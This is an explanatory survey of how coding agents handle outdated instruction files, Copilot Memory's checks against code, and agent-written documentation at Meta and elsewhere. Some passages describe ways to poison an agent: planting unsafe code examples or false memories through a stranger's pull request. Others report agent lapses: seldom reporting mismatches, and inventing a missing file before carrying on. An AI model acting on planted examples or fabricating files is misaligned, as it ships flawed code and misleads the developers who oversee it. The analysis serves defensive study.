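| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

One sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent for the two agents combined. This effect doesn't depend on anyone finding the outdated line first.

### A wrong standard compared with none

Would the agents have done better with no file at all? Xu and Wu had no such condition, but Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, did. They chose ten coding decisions on which they considered one form better, such as storing money as whole cents rather than as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The existing code used the better form throughout. Agents then wrote a series of new functions under three conditions, with ten trials of twelve tasks in each:

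- With a written standard that agreed with the code, agents used the better form in 100 percent of decisions.
- With no standard, so that they had only the code as an example, they used it in 33 percent.
- With a standard that required the worse form, they used it in 0 percent.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. The numbers support this, but correcting the file helps far more than deleting it. The 33 percent figure also shows that agents do not reliably copy conventions from the surrounding code. They seem able to, since Xu and Wu's agents often matched the code when instructed to, although the two experiments used different tasks and models.

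The researchers themselves judged which choices were "better", and a few of the ten decisions are debatable. For instance, they count reading a field with a default value as better than accessing it directly, but a default can hide missing data. The results are so lopsided that dropping a debatable item or two wouldn't change the overall finding. The standard had never been true of the code, so it was wrong from the start rather than out of date, but an agent that sees only the current files can't tell the difference.

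In a related experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues used two harnesses to run 39 trials in which a standard and the code disagreed. Agents followed the standard in all 39, whether it required the better form or the worse one.

### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu's explanation starts with the wording of the files. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" reads as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. If the code changes, the description becomes false but still reads as a command. The line also outranks the code in the instruction hierarchy, because it reaches the model in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output. Claude Code introduces that message with a statement that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior".

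*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI strengthened this ranking in one model, GPT-5-Mini, by training it on examples of conflicting instructions. Its average robustness score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. According to Xu and Wu, such training defends against prompt injection but also leads models to favour an outdated description over up-to-date code.

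Xu and Wu derived two predictions from this account. Agents should follow a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and an instruction to follow the code should reverse this. Both predictions came true, and they say the results are consistent with their explanation. However, the same results would be expected if agents preferred the file for another reason. A model might give more weight to an explicit rule than to a pattern it has to infer. Or it might reason that the rule shows what the team wants and that the code hasn't been updated to match. Claude Code's reply about modules that "go against CLAUDE.md" fits the second explanation. In each case, an agent that obeys its user would still follow the code when told to. The remedy therefore shows that agents apply an order of precedence when someone states it, but not why they put the file first when nobody does.

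The sentence also combines an instruction about which source takes precedence with a request for a list of inconsistencies. The request alone can't have been enough to improve Claude Code's behavior, because the agent was already reporting the conflicts and following the file anyway. Codex hardly ever reported them without the sentence, so part of its improvement may have come from having to compare the two sources.

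The results from Mohammadi and colleagues fit the explanation less well than they first appear to. Their standard was a file in the project folder called STYLE.md. Harnesses don't normally load this file automatically, as they do AGENTS.md, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool and received it as tool output, just like the code. If rank depended only on message type, the standard and the code should have ranked equally. Xu and Wu could answer that the tasks told agents to reread the standard, which gave it the user's authority. That is a reasonable reply, but the explanation then depends on what the user appears to endorse as well as where the text arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the written form of the rule or the order of reading was responsible.

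OpenAI's published rules for its models complicate the account further. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool output no authority by default, which is the part that Xu and Wu cite. But it also expects a coding assistant to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, because a user who requests a feature implicitly delegates authority to them. And it exempts models from instructions "suspected to be mistaken". Eight modules that all use `logging` would seem to be good grounds for suspecting a line that requires `print`. A model that applied this document carefully could therefore have followed the code, or at least had a reason to question the file. If hierarchy training does cause the behaviour, the models have learned something cruder than the written policy. (The document covers OpenAI's models only, and Claude Code behaved much the same way.)

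The hierarchy also may not apply to this conflict at all. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the ranking as a way to choose between conflicting instructions from different sources, but a line of code that calls `logging` is not an instruction. Xu and Wu's argument requires that the training also makes models give less weight to tool output as evidence, and no one has tested this directly.

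*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) put contradictory rules in different parts of the prompt and recorded which ones nine older models obeyed. Rules in project files, the system prompt and the user's message tied, and all three ranked above rules in tool descriptions. Xu and Wu cite this result in support of the theory, but a tool description tells the model what a tool does and is not the tool's output. The tie also fits the theory poorly, because the trained ranking puts system messages above user messages.

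The content of a rule, as well as its position, evidently affects whether an agent follows it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, although the rules on those subjects were in the same message as all the others.

A more direct test would use the same rule, identically worded, in two places. In half the runs the harness would load it in AGENTS.md, and in the other half the agent would find it in an ordinary file that it wasn't asked to read. The hierarchy is a plausible contributor for now, and it would be a convincing cause if agents obeyed the rule in AGENTS.md but ignored it in the ordinary file.

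### The cost of putting the code first

In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was the outdated source, so following the code was always right. In real conflicts, the file can be right and the code wrong, and nobody has measured how much harm the sentence does in those cases. The following is analysis, not a finding from the experiments.

The code may be older than the instructions. A team that decides to replace `print` with `logging` can update AGENTS.md the same day, but converting the modules may take months. With Xu and Wu's sentence, agents would keep writing `print` in the meantime, adding to the code that needs converting. Most of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found already broken were newer than the code that broke them.

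The code may also be wrong. Suppose old modules build database queries by joining strings, which lets attackers insert their own commands, and the team adds a line to CLAUDE.md forbidding it. An agent that follows existing code over the file could copy the vulnerability into every new module.

The code may also be hostile. For anything that looks like a convention, the sentence weakens the protection that the hierarchy gives. Someone who can't edit AGENTS.md might still get a few files that set an unsafe example into the repository, perhaps inside a copied library that no one reads closely. An agent would then have to decide whether that example counts as the project's convention.

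A rough calculation shows how much depends on which source is usually outdated. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the file is the outdated one, and suppose that agents follow the file and the code at the rates Xu and Wu measured, whichever source is right. The share of choices that match the correct source is then:

without the sentence: 0.042p + 0.901(1 − p)

with the sentence: at most 0.914p + 0.086(1 − p)

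The sentence increases the share of correct choices only if the file is outdated in more than about half of conflicts. If the file is outdated in 80 percent of them, the share rises from 21 percent to about 75 percent, but if it is outdated in only 30 percent, the share falls from 64 percent to at most 33 percent. Real agents might well do better, because they could notice that a rule concerns security or that a migration is under way.

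Marking the rules that the code does not yet follow, as Ghimire and Damian advise, would avoid some of the trade-off. Xu and Wu suggest that model makers draw a related distinction, between rules and descriptions. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" whatever the code looks like, but it can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. Many real lines are both, though, such as a ban on a library that the code still uses. Asking for a list of inconsistencies, which is also part of the remedy, has none of these drawbacks and gives the team what it needs to correct whichever source is wrong.

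### A stale test command, call by call

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (*When Instruction Files Go Stale*, 2026) studied lines that had become outdated naturally. They searched GitHub for instruction files that named a path the project had since moved, and selected three. Each line was correct when the maintainers wrote it and remained through every later edit of its file, 13 edits in one case. The researchers planted small bugs in the projects and asked Claude Code to fix them with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. The experiment included 732 runs across 22 bugs and two models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), with several repeats.

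One line came from pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs without running them. Its AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` and did not update the command. In one task, the researchers reversed a condition in the code so that a test failed. A typical run by Sonnet with the stale line took six tool calls:

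1. The agent searched for the relevant code.
2. It read the file.
3. It corrected the condition, which fixed the bug.
4. It ran the command from AGENTS.md to check the fix. The folder no longer existed, so no tests ran.
5. It tried again to run the tests, without managing to verify the fix.
6. It ran the tests successfully.

With the corrected line, the agent made the same first three calls and then finished the job with a single test run, for a total of four calls. With the line removed, it needed two attempts at testing, for a total of five calls.

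The fourth call's failure was easy to miss because the harness recorded it as a success. Pytest, the test runner, exits with an error when it finds no tests. But the agent had piped the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines of its input. A shell normally reports the exit status of the last program in a pipeline, and `tail` had succeeded. To learn that no tests had run, the agent had to notice the message in the printed output.

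In 64 of the 80 runs with pyflow's stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. Haiku sometimes discarded the error messages, so the output contained no warning either. Two of Haiku's runs ended without a working test run at the new location.

The other two lines had less effect. In aghub, a Rust project, CLAUDE.md describes how to add support for a new agent and names a folder that has moved. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction files give the old location of one piece of code.

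| Project and stale line | Runs that used the old path, line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow: a test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub: a procedure for adding an agent | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog: the location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether agents acted on an outdated line depended on whether the task led them to what the line described. Every pyflow fix ended with a test run, so agents almost always used the command. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the cog tasks needed the file that the line named. The researchers included that case for contrast, so it does not show that outdated locations are harmless in general.

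Agents still used the old folder in a quarter of runs when aghub's line was deleted, because they guessed the folder's name from the code's structure. Only correcting the line prevented this.

### Interest on a one-line debt

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a stale line as documentation debt. The term extends an old comparison in software engineering between a shortcut and a loan. The principal is the work of fixing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes until then. For a stale line, the principal is a one-line edit, and the interest is the extra work in every run that reaches the line.

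On the pyflow tasks, Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, so the interest was two calls. Suppose a team's agents start 20 tasks a day that end with these tests. After 50 working days, they have paid it 1,000 times:

stale line: 1,000 × 7.8 = 7,800 calls

corrected line: 1,000 × 5.8 = 5,800 calls

Adding `analysis/` to one line would have prevented these 2,000 unnecessary calls. Deleting the line would have saved no calls, because Sonnet also averaged 7.8 without it, when it had to work out how to run the tests by itself. If about half of the first checks again tested nothing, the agents would also have made roughly 475 empty checks.

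The figure of two calls is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku followed the stale command almost as often as Sonnet, but its runs varied too much to show any difference in effort. A stale line that no task reaches, like the one in cog, causes no extra effort however many runs there are.

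Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the state of the line, so a benchmark that scores only the final code would have shown no problem. The maintainers would probably not have noticed one either. In the 133 runs where an agent used an outdated path, it recovered in 130, mostly by searching the repository. It mentioned the mismatch in its final reply in only 21 and never suggested correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents had been asked to fix bugs, and unrequested edits can be a nuisance, as Codex's rewrites show, but suggesting the edit would have taken little effort.

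The low rate of reporting is surprising because the same model, Sonnet 5.5, reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs in Xu and Wu's experiment. Timing may explain part of the difference, since an agent has already solved the problem of an outdated path by the time it writes its reply, while a conflict over conventions is still present in the code it is about to hand over. When Sonnet encountered pyflow's stale command mostly while checking its fix, near the end of the run, it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 final replies. When it encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never mentioned the folder.

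Mehtiyev and colleagues propose several safeguards but have not tested them. When a harness loads an instruction file, it could check the paths listed there, much as GitHub's Copilot checks its stored facts, and flag any that don't exist. A shell setting called `pipefail` would make a chain of programs report failure if any of them failed. Agents could also treat "no tests ran" as a failed check.

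### Why wrong conventions do more damage

If an instruction file points to a folder that no longer exists, the agent gets an error and looks elsewhere. Following a stale convention produces no error. A call to `print` works just as well in a project that uses `logging`, so the agent gets no sign that it should do something different. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code passed every test while using the wrong convention in most of its choices. Such mistakes stay in the code, where the next agent may take them as examples of the project's conventions.

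The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. Following an outdated convention for how functions signal errors can break other code, and a test will sometimes catch that. A stale path can do lasting damage if the agent creates something there. The instruction in aghub is about adding new code to a folder that no longer exists, but all of the tasks were bug fixes, so no agent had to follow it. An agent that did might recreate the old folder and put a new file where the program never looks for it. There is some reason to worry about this, because when Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files that a task depended on, Claude Code with a Haiku model made up the missing file in 3 of 8 runs and carried on.

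## GitHub Copilot's memory: shared facts checked against the code before use

Copilot Memory, the shared store that GitHub runs for its Copilot agents, keeps each fact about a repository with a list of the code lines that support it. GitHub prompts the agent to read those lines before relying on the fact. Instruction files rarely give evidence for their statements, so an agent that reads "Use print() for progress messages" in one has to search the code to find out whether the statement is still true.

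Several Copilot products read and write this store. The coding agent, which GitHub now calls the cloud agent, works on an assigned task and opens a pull request. Copilot code review adds comments to pull requests, and Copilot CLI works in a developer's terminal.

### One fact, from pull request to deletion

GitHub illustrates the design with a project that states the version of its API (the interface through which other programs use it) in three places: the client library, the server code and the documentation. An experienced developer opens a pull request that sets all three to v2.1.4. While reviewing it, Copilot notices that the three belong together and calls a tool named `store_memory`, much as it would call a tool to read a file. The call creates an entry with four fields:

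| Field | Content in GitHub's example |
|---|---|
| `subject` | A short label for the topic, here keeping the API version in step |
| `fact` | "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation." |
| `citations` | Line 12 of `src/client/sdk/constants.ts`, line 8 of `server/routes/api.go` and line 37 of `docs/api-reference.md` |
| `reason` | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs, and a record of the locations helps to prevent one |

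The fact leaves out the version number, so it stays true after the next release. The `reason` field records the rationale, which Zarzycki found missing from about three quarters of the directives in instruction files.

When someone starts a new session on the repository, the harness adds the most recent entries to the prompt, and the model then has to determine which are relevant to the task. The design GitHub described in January 2026 had no similarity search, though GitHub planned to add a search tool and weighted ranking later. In a busy repository, newer entries could therefore keep an older one that was still correct out of the prompt.

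If a developer now asks the coding agent to raise the version to v2.2.0, the agent finds the entry in its prompt and opens the three cited lines. If they support the fact, the agent updates all three files, and GitHub encourages it to store the entry again, which refreshes the timestamp. If the code contradicts the fact, or a citation points to a line that doesn't exist, GitHub encourages the agent to store a corrected version. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub found no significant delay in its tests.

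A citation by line number can become wrong when the file is edited, even if the fact it supports is still true. If someone adds a three-line licence notice at the top of `constants.ts`, the version moves from line 12 to line 15, and the citation points to unrelated code. An agent that checks only line 12 may then discard a good entry, when reading a little further would have let it repair the citation.

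GitHub deletes an entry after 28 days if no session uses it, though it says the timer "may reset" when Copilot validates and uses the entry. This clears out old observations without anyone having to judge them, but it also removes correct facts that a project needs only occasionally. If the project in the example releases a new API version every 60 days and no agent uses the entry in between, GitHub will have deleted it a month before the next release. Such facts are some of the most worth storing, because people are likely to forget them too.

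### Checking at the time of use

GitHub considered a central background service that would merge duplicate entries in the store, settle conflicts between entries, track which branches the team had merged or abandoned, and remove stale information. It decided against this because of the engineering work and the cost of running language models over so many repositories. Entries would also still have needed checking at the time of use.

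Agents check entries against the code before using them because a repository can have dozens of branches, or parallel versions of the code. Suppose one developer is switching the project to a new logging format on a branch, while the main code still has the old one. An entry that describes the new format is true only on that branch, so a central service can't mark it true or false for the whole repository. An agent that opens the cited lines can check the entry against the version it is about to edit. If the team abandons the branch, the entry fails the check in later sessions on the main code.

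Agents also check only the entries that a session needs, but they repeat the check in every session that uses a popular entry, even if the code hasn't changed. They compare each entry with the code but don't systematically compare entries with each other, so the store can contain two facts that contradict each other as long as neither contradicts its own citations. A central service could look for such pairs. GitHub's 28-day deletion does a small part of a curator's job, but it doesn't depend on what an entry contains.

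### Access, and changes since January 2026

At first, Copilot Memory held only facts about repositories. In May 2026 it also began to store personal preferences, as announced in GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). GitHub now documents two kinds of entry with different rules:

| | Repository facts | User preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The API version must match in three files | A preferred style of commit message |
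| Whose activity can create one | Anyone with write access to the repository and memory turned on | The user's own |
| Where Copilot applies it | In that repository, for every Copilot Memory user with access | In that user's sessions, in any repository |
| Evidence stored with it | Code locations | Citations that may quote the user |
| Check before use | The cited code on the current branch | The model's "best judgment" |
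| Applied in code review | Yes | No |
| Who can delete it | Repository owners | The user and, on company plans, an administrator |

Copilot can't use code to confirm that a developer likes short commit messages, so its check on preferences is looser. A mistaken preference affects only one person, but it applies in every repository that person works in. On company plans, preferences belong to the organisation that pays for the licence, and Copilot retrieves them only when that organisation is paying.

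The write permission required for repository facts applies to the person whose action started Copilot's work, who may not have written the text Copilot reads. If a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request, the maintainer's access would seem to satisfy the rule, even though Copilot may draw a fact from what the stranger wrote. GitHub confirms that facts can come from pull requests closed without merging, and relies on the later check to keep those facts from affecting Copilot's behaviour.

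The procedure for renewing and correcting entries has changed since January. According to Microsoft, an agent that has verified an entry can now upvote it instead of storing a duplicate, or downvote an outdated entry and store a replacement. A user who asks Copilot to forget something also only casts a downvote, so a repository administrator has to delete a wrong fact in the settings to remove it for everyone. Since May, administrators can also switch memory off for a whole repository, but according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), this leaves the existing facts in place. A bad entry may therefore still be there when they turn memory back on.

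GitHub has also made the store more widely available. Users had to opt in in January, but in March GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers. In June, GitHub added user preferences to company plans and gave administrators tools to export and bulk-delete them (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). In October, it made the Copilot harness the default for new sessions in VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor (GitHub, 2026). That harness uses Copilot Memory by default, while the older one keeps its notes in files on the user's machine. Microsoft plans to remove the older harness in February 2027.

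An experimental option stores repository facts in a project file, `.github/copilot-memories.jsonl`, instead of GitHub's cloud. A team that commits this file can review entries like any other change and see who added them. Facts committed only on an abandoned branch stay on that branch. But GitHub's memory settings and company policies don't apply to the file, and Microsoft warns that an agent may include it in its own commits. Microsoft recommends ordinary project documentation or instruction files for requirements that a team has reviewed and depends on.

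### Sharing a fact, and sharing a mistake

Products that share a store can use one another's findings. In another of GitHub's examples, code review finds a logging convention in a pull request and stores it: log files are named in the form `app-YYYYMMDD.log` and written with the Winston library. Later, the coding agent is asked to build a new service, finds the entry in its prompt, checks it and uses the same format. When a developer then asks Copilot CLI for help with a bug, it can go straight to the right log file.

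A mistaken entry spreads between agents in the same way. Suppose code review saw only two services that used this format and concluded that all services should, although the team meant to replace it. The coding agent checks the citations, finds the two services and builds a third with the same format. The next agent to check the entry will then find three examples in the code instead of two. Code review may also start to flag developers' use of the new format.

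Sharing can weaken review as a safeguard, too. Suppose that the coding agent makes a certain mistake in 20 of every 100 tasks, and that code review, judging independently, misses 30 percent of those mistakes:

separate knowledge: 20 × 0.30 = 6 mistakes get through

the same false entry, believed by both: up to 20 × 1.00 = 20 get through

These rates are invented, and code review may well catch the problem despite the false entry. Corrections also spread just as easily, because one session that replaces a false entry fixes it for every later session that loads it. The outcome depends on how often agents recognise a false entry when they read one, which GitHub tried to test.

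### GitHub's tests

All published results for Copilot Memory are GitHub's own measurements. Outside researchers have tested other memory systems on real repository histories, for instance in *MemDev-Bench* (2026).

In a first test, GitHub seeded repositories with false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently checked the citations, found the contradictions and stored corrected versions. It concludes that the check "robustly prevented the risk of misleading memories", but does not give the number of cases or a failure rate.

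The second test measured whether memory improves code review. For each repository, GitHub ran agents on old tasks and let them fill the store as they worked, then ran code review on later pull requests. It deliberately overrepresented memories from branches that had been abandoned or closed without merging, so that the store would be at least as unreliable as a real one. Precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct, rose by 3 percent. Recall, the share of real problems the reviewer finds, rose by 4 percent. This test is better evidence about ordinary use than the one with seeded memories, because the agents wrote the entries themselves and some of the errors were presumably subtle. But the figures are for all reviews combined, so they don't show whether memory made some reviews worse.

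GitHub also ran A/B tests on working developers, comparing Copilot with memory to Copilot without it:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent's pull requests that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Positive feedback on code review comments | 75% | 77% |

GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The coding agent's gain is large, with 10% of its pull requests going unmerged with memory, compared with 17% without it.

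The tests show that memory as a whole was useful to developers. They can't show how much the citation check contributed, because no group of developers had memory without the check. They also don't rule out harm in individual cases. If, out of every 100 pull requests, memory caused 9 more to be merged and prevented 2 others from being merged, the merge rate would rise from 83 to 90 percent, as it did. Developers can also merge a pull request that contains a mistake. A version number missing from one file, for example, might go unnoticed until another program fails to connect.

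### When every citation checks out

The seeded memories were about the easiest kind to catch. Each contradicted the code and had citations that didn't support it, so an agent had two chances to notice the problem. The API version example can produce a harder case, analyzed below. GitHub has not reported testing this kind of case.

Suppose that a month after code review stored the entry, the team adds a mobile app. Its configuration file, `mobile/app.json`, also has to contain the API version. Nobody updates the entry, and a developer asks the coding agent to move the project to v2.2.0:

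1. The agent finds the entry in its prompt and opens the three cited lines.
2. All three read v2.1.4, as the entry would lead it to expect, so the check succeeds.
3. The agent changes the three files to v2.2.0, and the mobile app stays at v2.1.4.
4. Code review reads the same entry, sees that the pull request covers all three locations and finds nothing missing.
5. One of the agents upvotes the entry, and the 28-day timer may start again.

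The entry is still right that the client, the server and the documentation must match, and its citations are accurate. The agent's mistake is to treat those three locations as the complete list. Opening them can't reveal a fourth, and the entry won't expire while the project keeps using it.

In this case, the agent might have done better with no memory. An agent changing a version number in an unfamiliar project would probably search all the files for "2.1.4" and find the mobile app along with the rest. The entry gives it a reason to skip that search. Rewording the entry as an instruction to search for the current version number, with the three files as known examples, would reduce the danger. A test that fails whenever the numbers differ would be safer still, provided someone adds the mobile app to it.

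In *Memory is an Action, Not a Database*, a commentary on GitHub's design, Siddique argues that the check establishes whether the cited lines still exist, but not whether the memory "still mean[s] what we think it means" after the surrounding code has changed. This somewhat understates the design, since GitHub also prompts the agent to judge accuracy and relevance. But the agent bases that judgement mainly on the lines that an earlier session chose, and in the mobile app example those lines look correct.

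Rules are also hard to check because code can show what a project does but not always what it ought to do. Three identical version numbers may have to match, or they may just happen to match today. The developer's decision to change all three at once was better evidence of a rule, but it is in the pull request, not in the cited lines.

The difficulty is greatest when someone breaks the rule. Suppose a new developer opens a pull request that changes only the client to v2.2.0. GitHub intends code review to point out the two missing updates. But the cited lines no longer match on that branch, and GitHub also encourages agents to correct memories that the code contradicts. The reviewing agent has to work out that the code is wrong and the memory is right. The `reason` field should help, since it explains what a mismatch would break. If the agent trusts the code instead, it approves the mistake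 and may also downvote a correct rule for everyone else.

### Whether anything enforces the check

GitHub's public statements differ in how much they promise. The design post says the agent is "prompted to verify" each memory and "encouraged" to correct it. The current documentation is firmer: "Only validated facts are used." The March announcement, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, makes the strongest promise, that stale or inaccurate context "is never used".

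The published design doesn't ensure that agents check every entry before using it. The harness puts entries into the prompt at the start of the session, so any false entry is already there when the model decides whether to open the cited lines. GitHub describes no program that withholds an entry until the check succeeds or stops an agent from acting on an unchecked one. The check appears to depend on the model following an instruction, as a line in AGENTS.md does. Agents followed the instruction consistently in GitHub's seeded test, and newer models may be even more reliable, but the test result doesn't guarantee the same behaviour outside the test.

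The harness could enforce part of the check before loading an entry. It could confirm that each cited file and line exists, and compare the line's text with a copy saved when the agent created the entry. This would catch every nonexistent citation with almost no computation. It couldn't establish that an existing line supports the fact, which takes judgement. An exact comparison would also flag the API entry after every release, because the version number on each cited line would have changed.

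Other systems check content before storing it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product for office work, uses classifiers to detect prompt injection and remove it before anything enters memory (Microsoft, 2026). *Remember Your Trace* (2026) describes RepoMemory, a store for generated code documentation that accepts documents as trusted references only after they pass verification. Research defences such as MemLineage use an entry's provenance instead. GitHub Copilot has a weaker control at this point, a permission prompt for `store_memory`. Since May, this prompt has stated whether the new entry will be private or visible to every contributor, which gives a developer a chance to refuse it.

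Checking an entry when it is written can keep a false one out of every later session, but it can't catch an entry that becomes false when the code changes. Code review's entry about the API version would have passed, because on that day there were only three files to update.

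## Documentation written by agents for agents: Meta's pipelines and other codebases

Copilot's agents store facts they come across while doing other work. A team can also have agents document a whole codebase in advance. In April 2026, Meta described doing this for one of its large data-processing pipelines, where coding agents had been slow to make useful edits and often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

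The pipeline spans four repositories and more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Adding one data field can require consistent changes to six subsystems, and some of the rules aren't obvious from the code. For example, two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produces wrong output without an error. Dozens of values marked "deprecated" have to stay in the code because the format of the pipeline's saved data depends on them.

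### How Meta's agents wrote the files

Two agents mapped the codebase. Another 11 then read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns make builds fail?
4. How does it depend on other modules?
5. What informal team knowledge do the code comments contain?

Meta says the fifth question was the most productive. In total, the agents documented more than 50 non-obvious patterns. In one, a pipeline stage gives a field a temporary name and a later stage renames it, so code that uses the wrong name fails silently.

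Two writer agents turned the answers into 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines, or about 1,000 tokens each. Each file lists commands to copy, the three to five most important source files, non-obvious patterns and links to related material. Agents load a file only when it is relevant. All 59 files together add up to about 59,000 tokens, or 6 percent of a million-token context window. Meta says they take up less than 0.1 percent of a modern context window, which can't be right, though that figure fits a single file.

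Critic agents reviewed the drafts in three rounds, and other agents made the corrections. The critics' scores rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Every few weeks, automated jobs check the file paths, look for gaps in coverage, rerun the critics and repair stale references.

The rise in scores is weak evidence of accuracy. Drafts revised in response to a critic tend to score higher with that critic, and Meta does not compare the scores with an engineer's judgement. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026), which describes a documentation system at Amazon, used a panel of judges from different model families than the agent under test, because models tend to favour output from their own family. The choice of judge affected the results. The panel marked 245 of the agent's statements correct and 57 incorrect, while a judge from the agent's own family marked 279 correct and 164 incorrect. Meta's check of file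 paths, which found no invented ones, is stronger evidence because a program can verify whether a file exists.

### What Meta measured

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code modules with a context file | about 5% (5 files) | 100% (59 files) |
| Source files covered | about 50 | more than 4,100 |
| Non-obvious patterns documented | 0 | more than 50 |
| Test queries passed | none existed | all of more than 55 |
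| Tool calls and tokens per task | agents without the files | about 40% fewer |

Most of these rows are counts of what the project produced. Full coverage means that every module has a file, but the file may still be wrong or unhelpful. Only the last row measures an effect on coding work, and it comes from a preliminary test on six tasks, for which Meta reports no success rates. Meta also says that working out how to make a complex change used to take about two days of research and talking to engineers and now takes about 30 minutes, but it doesn't explain how it got those figures.

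Researchers have found that generated instruction files often don't help. Meta replies, as others have, that those tests covered well-known public projects, not private code like its own. It also credits keeping its files short, loading them on demand and having critics review them. It did not test these features separately, so its recommended limit of 25 to 35 lines is based on experience.

### Codified Context: more documents, more upkeep

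Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes a much smaller project with far more documentation. A single developer, with a background in chemistry, directed Claude Code to write a multiplayer simulation of about 108,000 lines of C#. The documents form three layers:

- A "constitution" of about 660 lines, which the harness loads in every session. It contains conventions, build commands and a table that matches kinds of change to specialist agents.
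- Definitions of 19 specialist agents, with 115 to 1,233 lines each. More than half of this text is facts about the project. The networking agent's file, for example, explains how two players' machines compute the same result.
- A set of 34 specifications, each about one subsystem, which agents find by keyword search.

Together they total about 26,200 lines for 405 source files, while Meta's files total roughly 1,800 lines for ten times as many source files. The longer documents can hold more detail, but they also contain more statements that can go stale, and Vasilopoulos calls staleness the main way the system failed.

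At least twice, an outdated specification led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the developer had moved the characters' combat statistics to a system that computed them, but the combat specification still named the old fields, so the agent used those in its damage calculations. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Each mistake was noticed in the session where it occurred, but the developer had to diagnose it by hand.

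Upkeep took one to two hours a week, including a review of all the documents every two weeks. Vasilopoulos gives examples of benefits, such as a specification for saving games that agents used in 74 sessions without causing a bug in that subsystem. Vasilopoulos did not compare the project with one that lacked the documents, and does not claim that the documents caused these results.

### What a drift detector catches

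Vasilopoulos also wrote a drift detector, a script that runs at the start of a session. It reads recent Git commits and looks up the changed files in a map of which files belong to which subsystem. If a subsystem's code has changed but its specification hasn't, the script adds a warning to the context.

The detector doesn't compare what the specification says with the code. Suppose that its map links `combat.md` to a single source file, `Damage.cs`:

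| Event | Warning about `combat.md` | Is `combat.md` accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| `Damage.cs` starts using computed statistics | Yes | No |
| Someone renames a local variable in `Damage.cs` | Yes | Yes |
| The statistics change in `Stats.cs`, which the map lists under another subsystem | No | No |
| `Damage.cs` changes, and someone corrects only a spelling mistake in `combat.md` | No | No |
| `combat.md` was wrong from the start, and nothing changes | No | No |

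Checking names in the documents against the code, as Treude and Baltes did, would catch different errors, but it would probably have missed the combat case because the old fields were apparently still in the code. *DocSync* (2026) explains why some drift is hard to detect. A program can easily detect a new function parameter. But if a function keeps its signature and starts accepting a smaller range of values, the documentation becomes wrong with no visible change in how other code calls the function. Vasilopoulos suggests comparing the meaning of a specification with the changed code, but has not built this.

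False alarms could be common. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 63.2 percent of agents' pull requests change code without updating documentation. Many of those changes presumably need no update, and a team that gets a warning for each one may start to ignore the warnings. But the omissions tend to last, since files changed without a documentation update were documented later at half the rate of files changed with one.

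Amazon's system has a similar detector that runs when developers merge code, using a registry that links code to documents. In 43 days it recorded no gaps, while other parts of the system found 92, for instance by comparing an agent's answers to support requests with an engineer's replies. Some of these gaps were facts that nobody had ever written down, so not all 92 were cases of drift that the detector missed. But as Masoero acknowledges, the detector can find only what the registry covers, so the lack of recorded gaps isn't evidence that the documents are current.

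### Writing a convention as a test

A drift warning still leaves someone to decide whether the document is wrong. Some knowledge can instead take a form that a program can check. Meta's rule about deprecated values might appear in a context file like this:

> Never remove a deprecated field type. Saved records may still use its number.

A team could also write it as a test. In this invented example, saved records contain the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 7:

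```python
NUMBERS_IN_SAVED_RECORDS = {1, 2, 3, 7}

def test_no_field_type_was_removed():
    numbers_in_code = {t.value for t in FieldType}
    assert NUMBERS_IN_SAVED_RECORDS <= numbers_in_code
```

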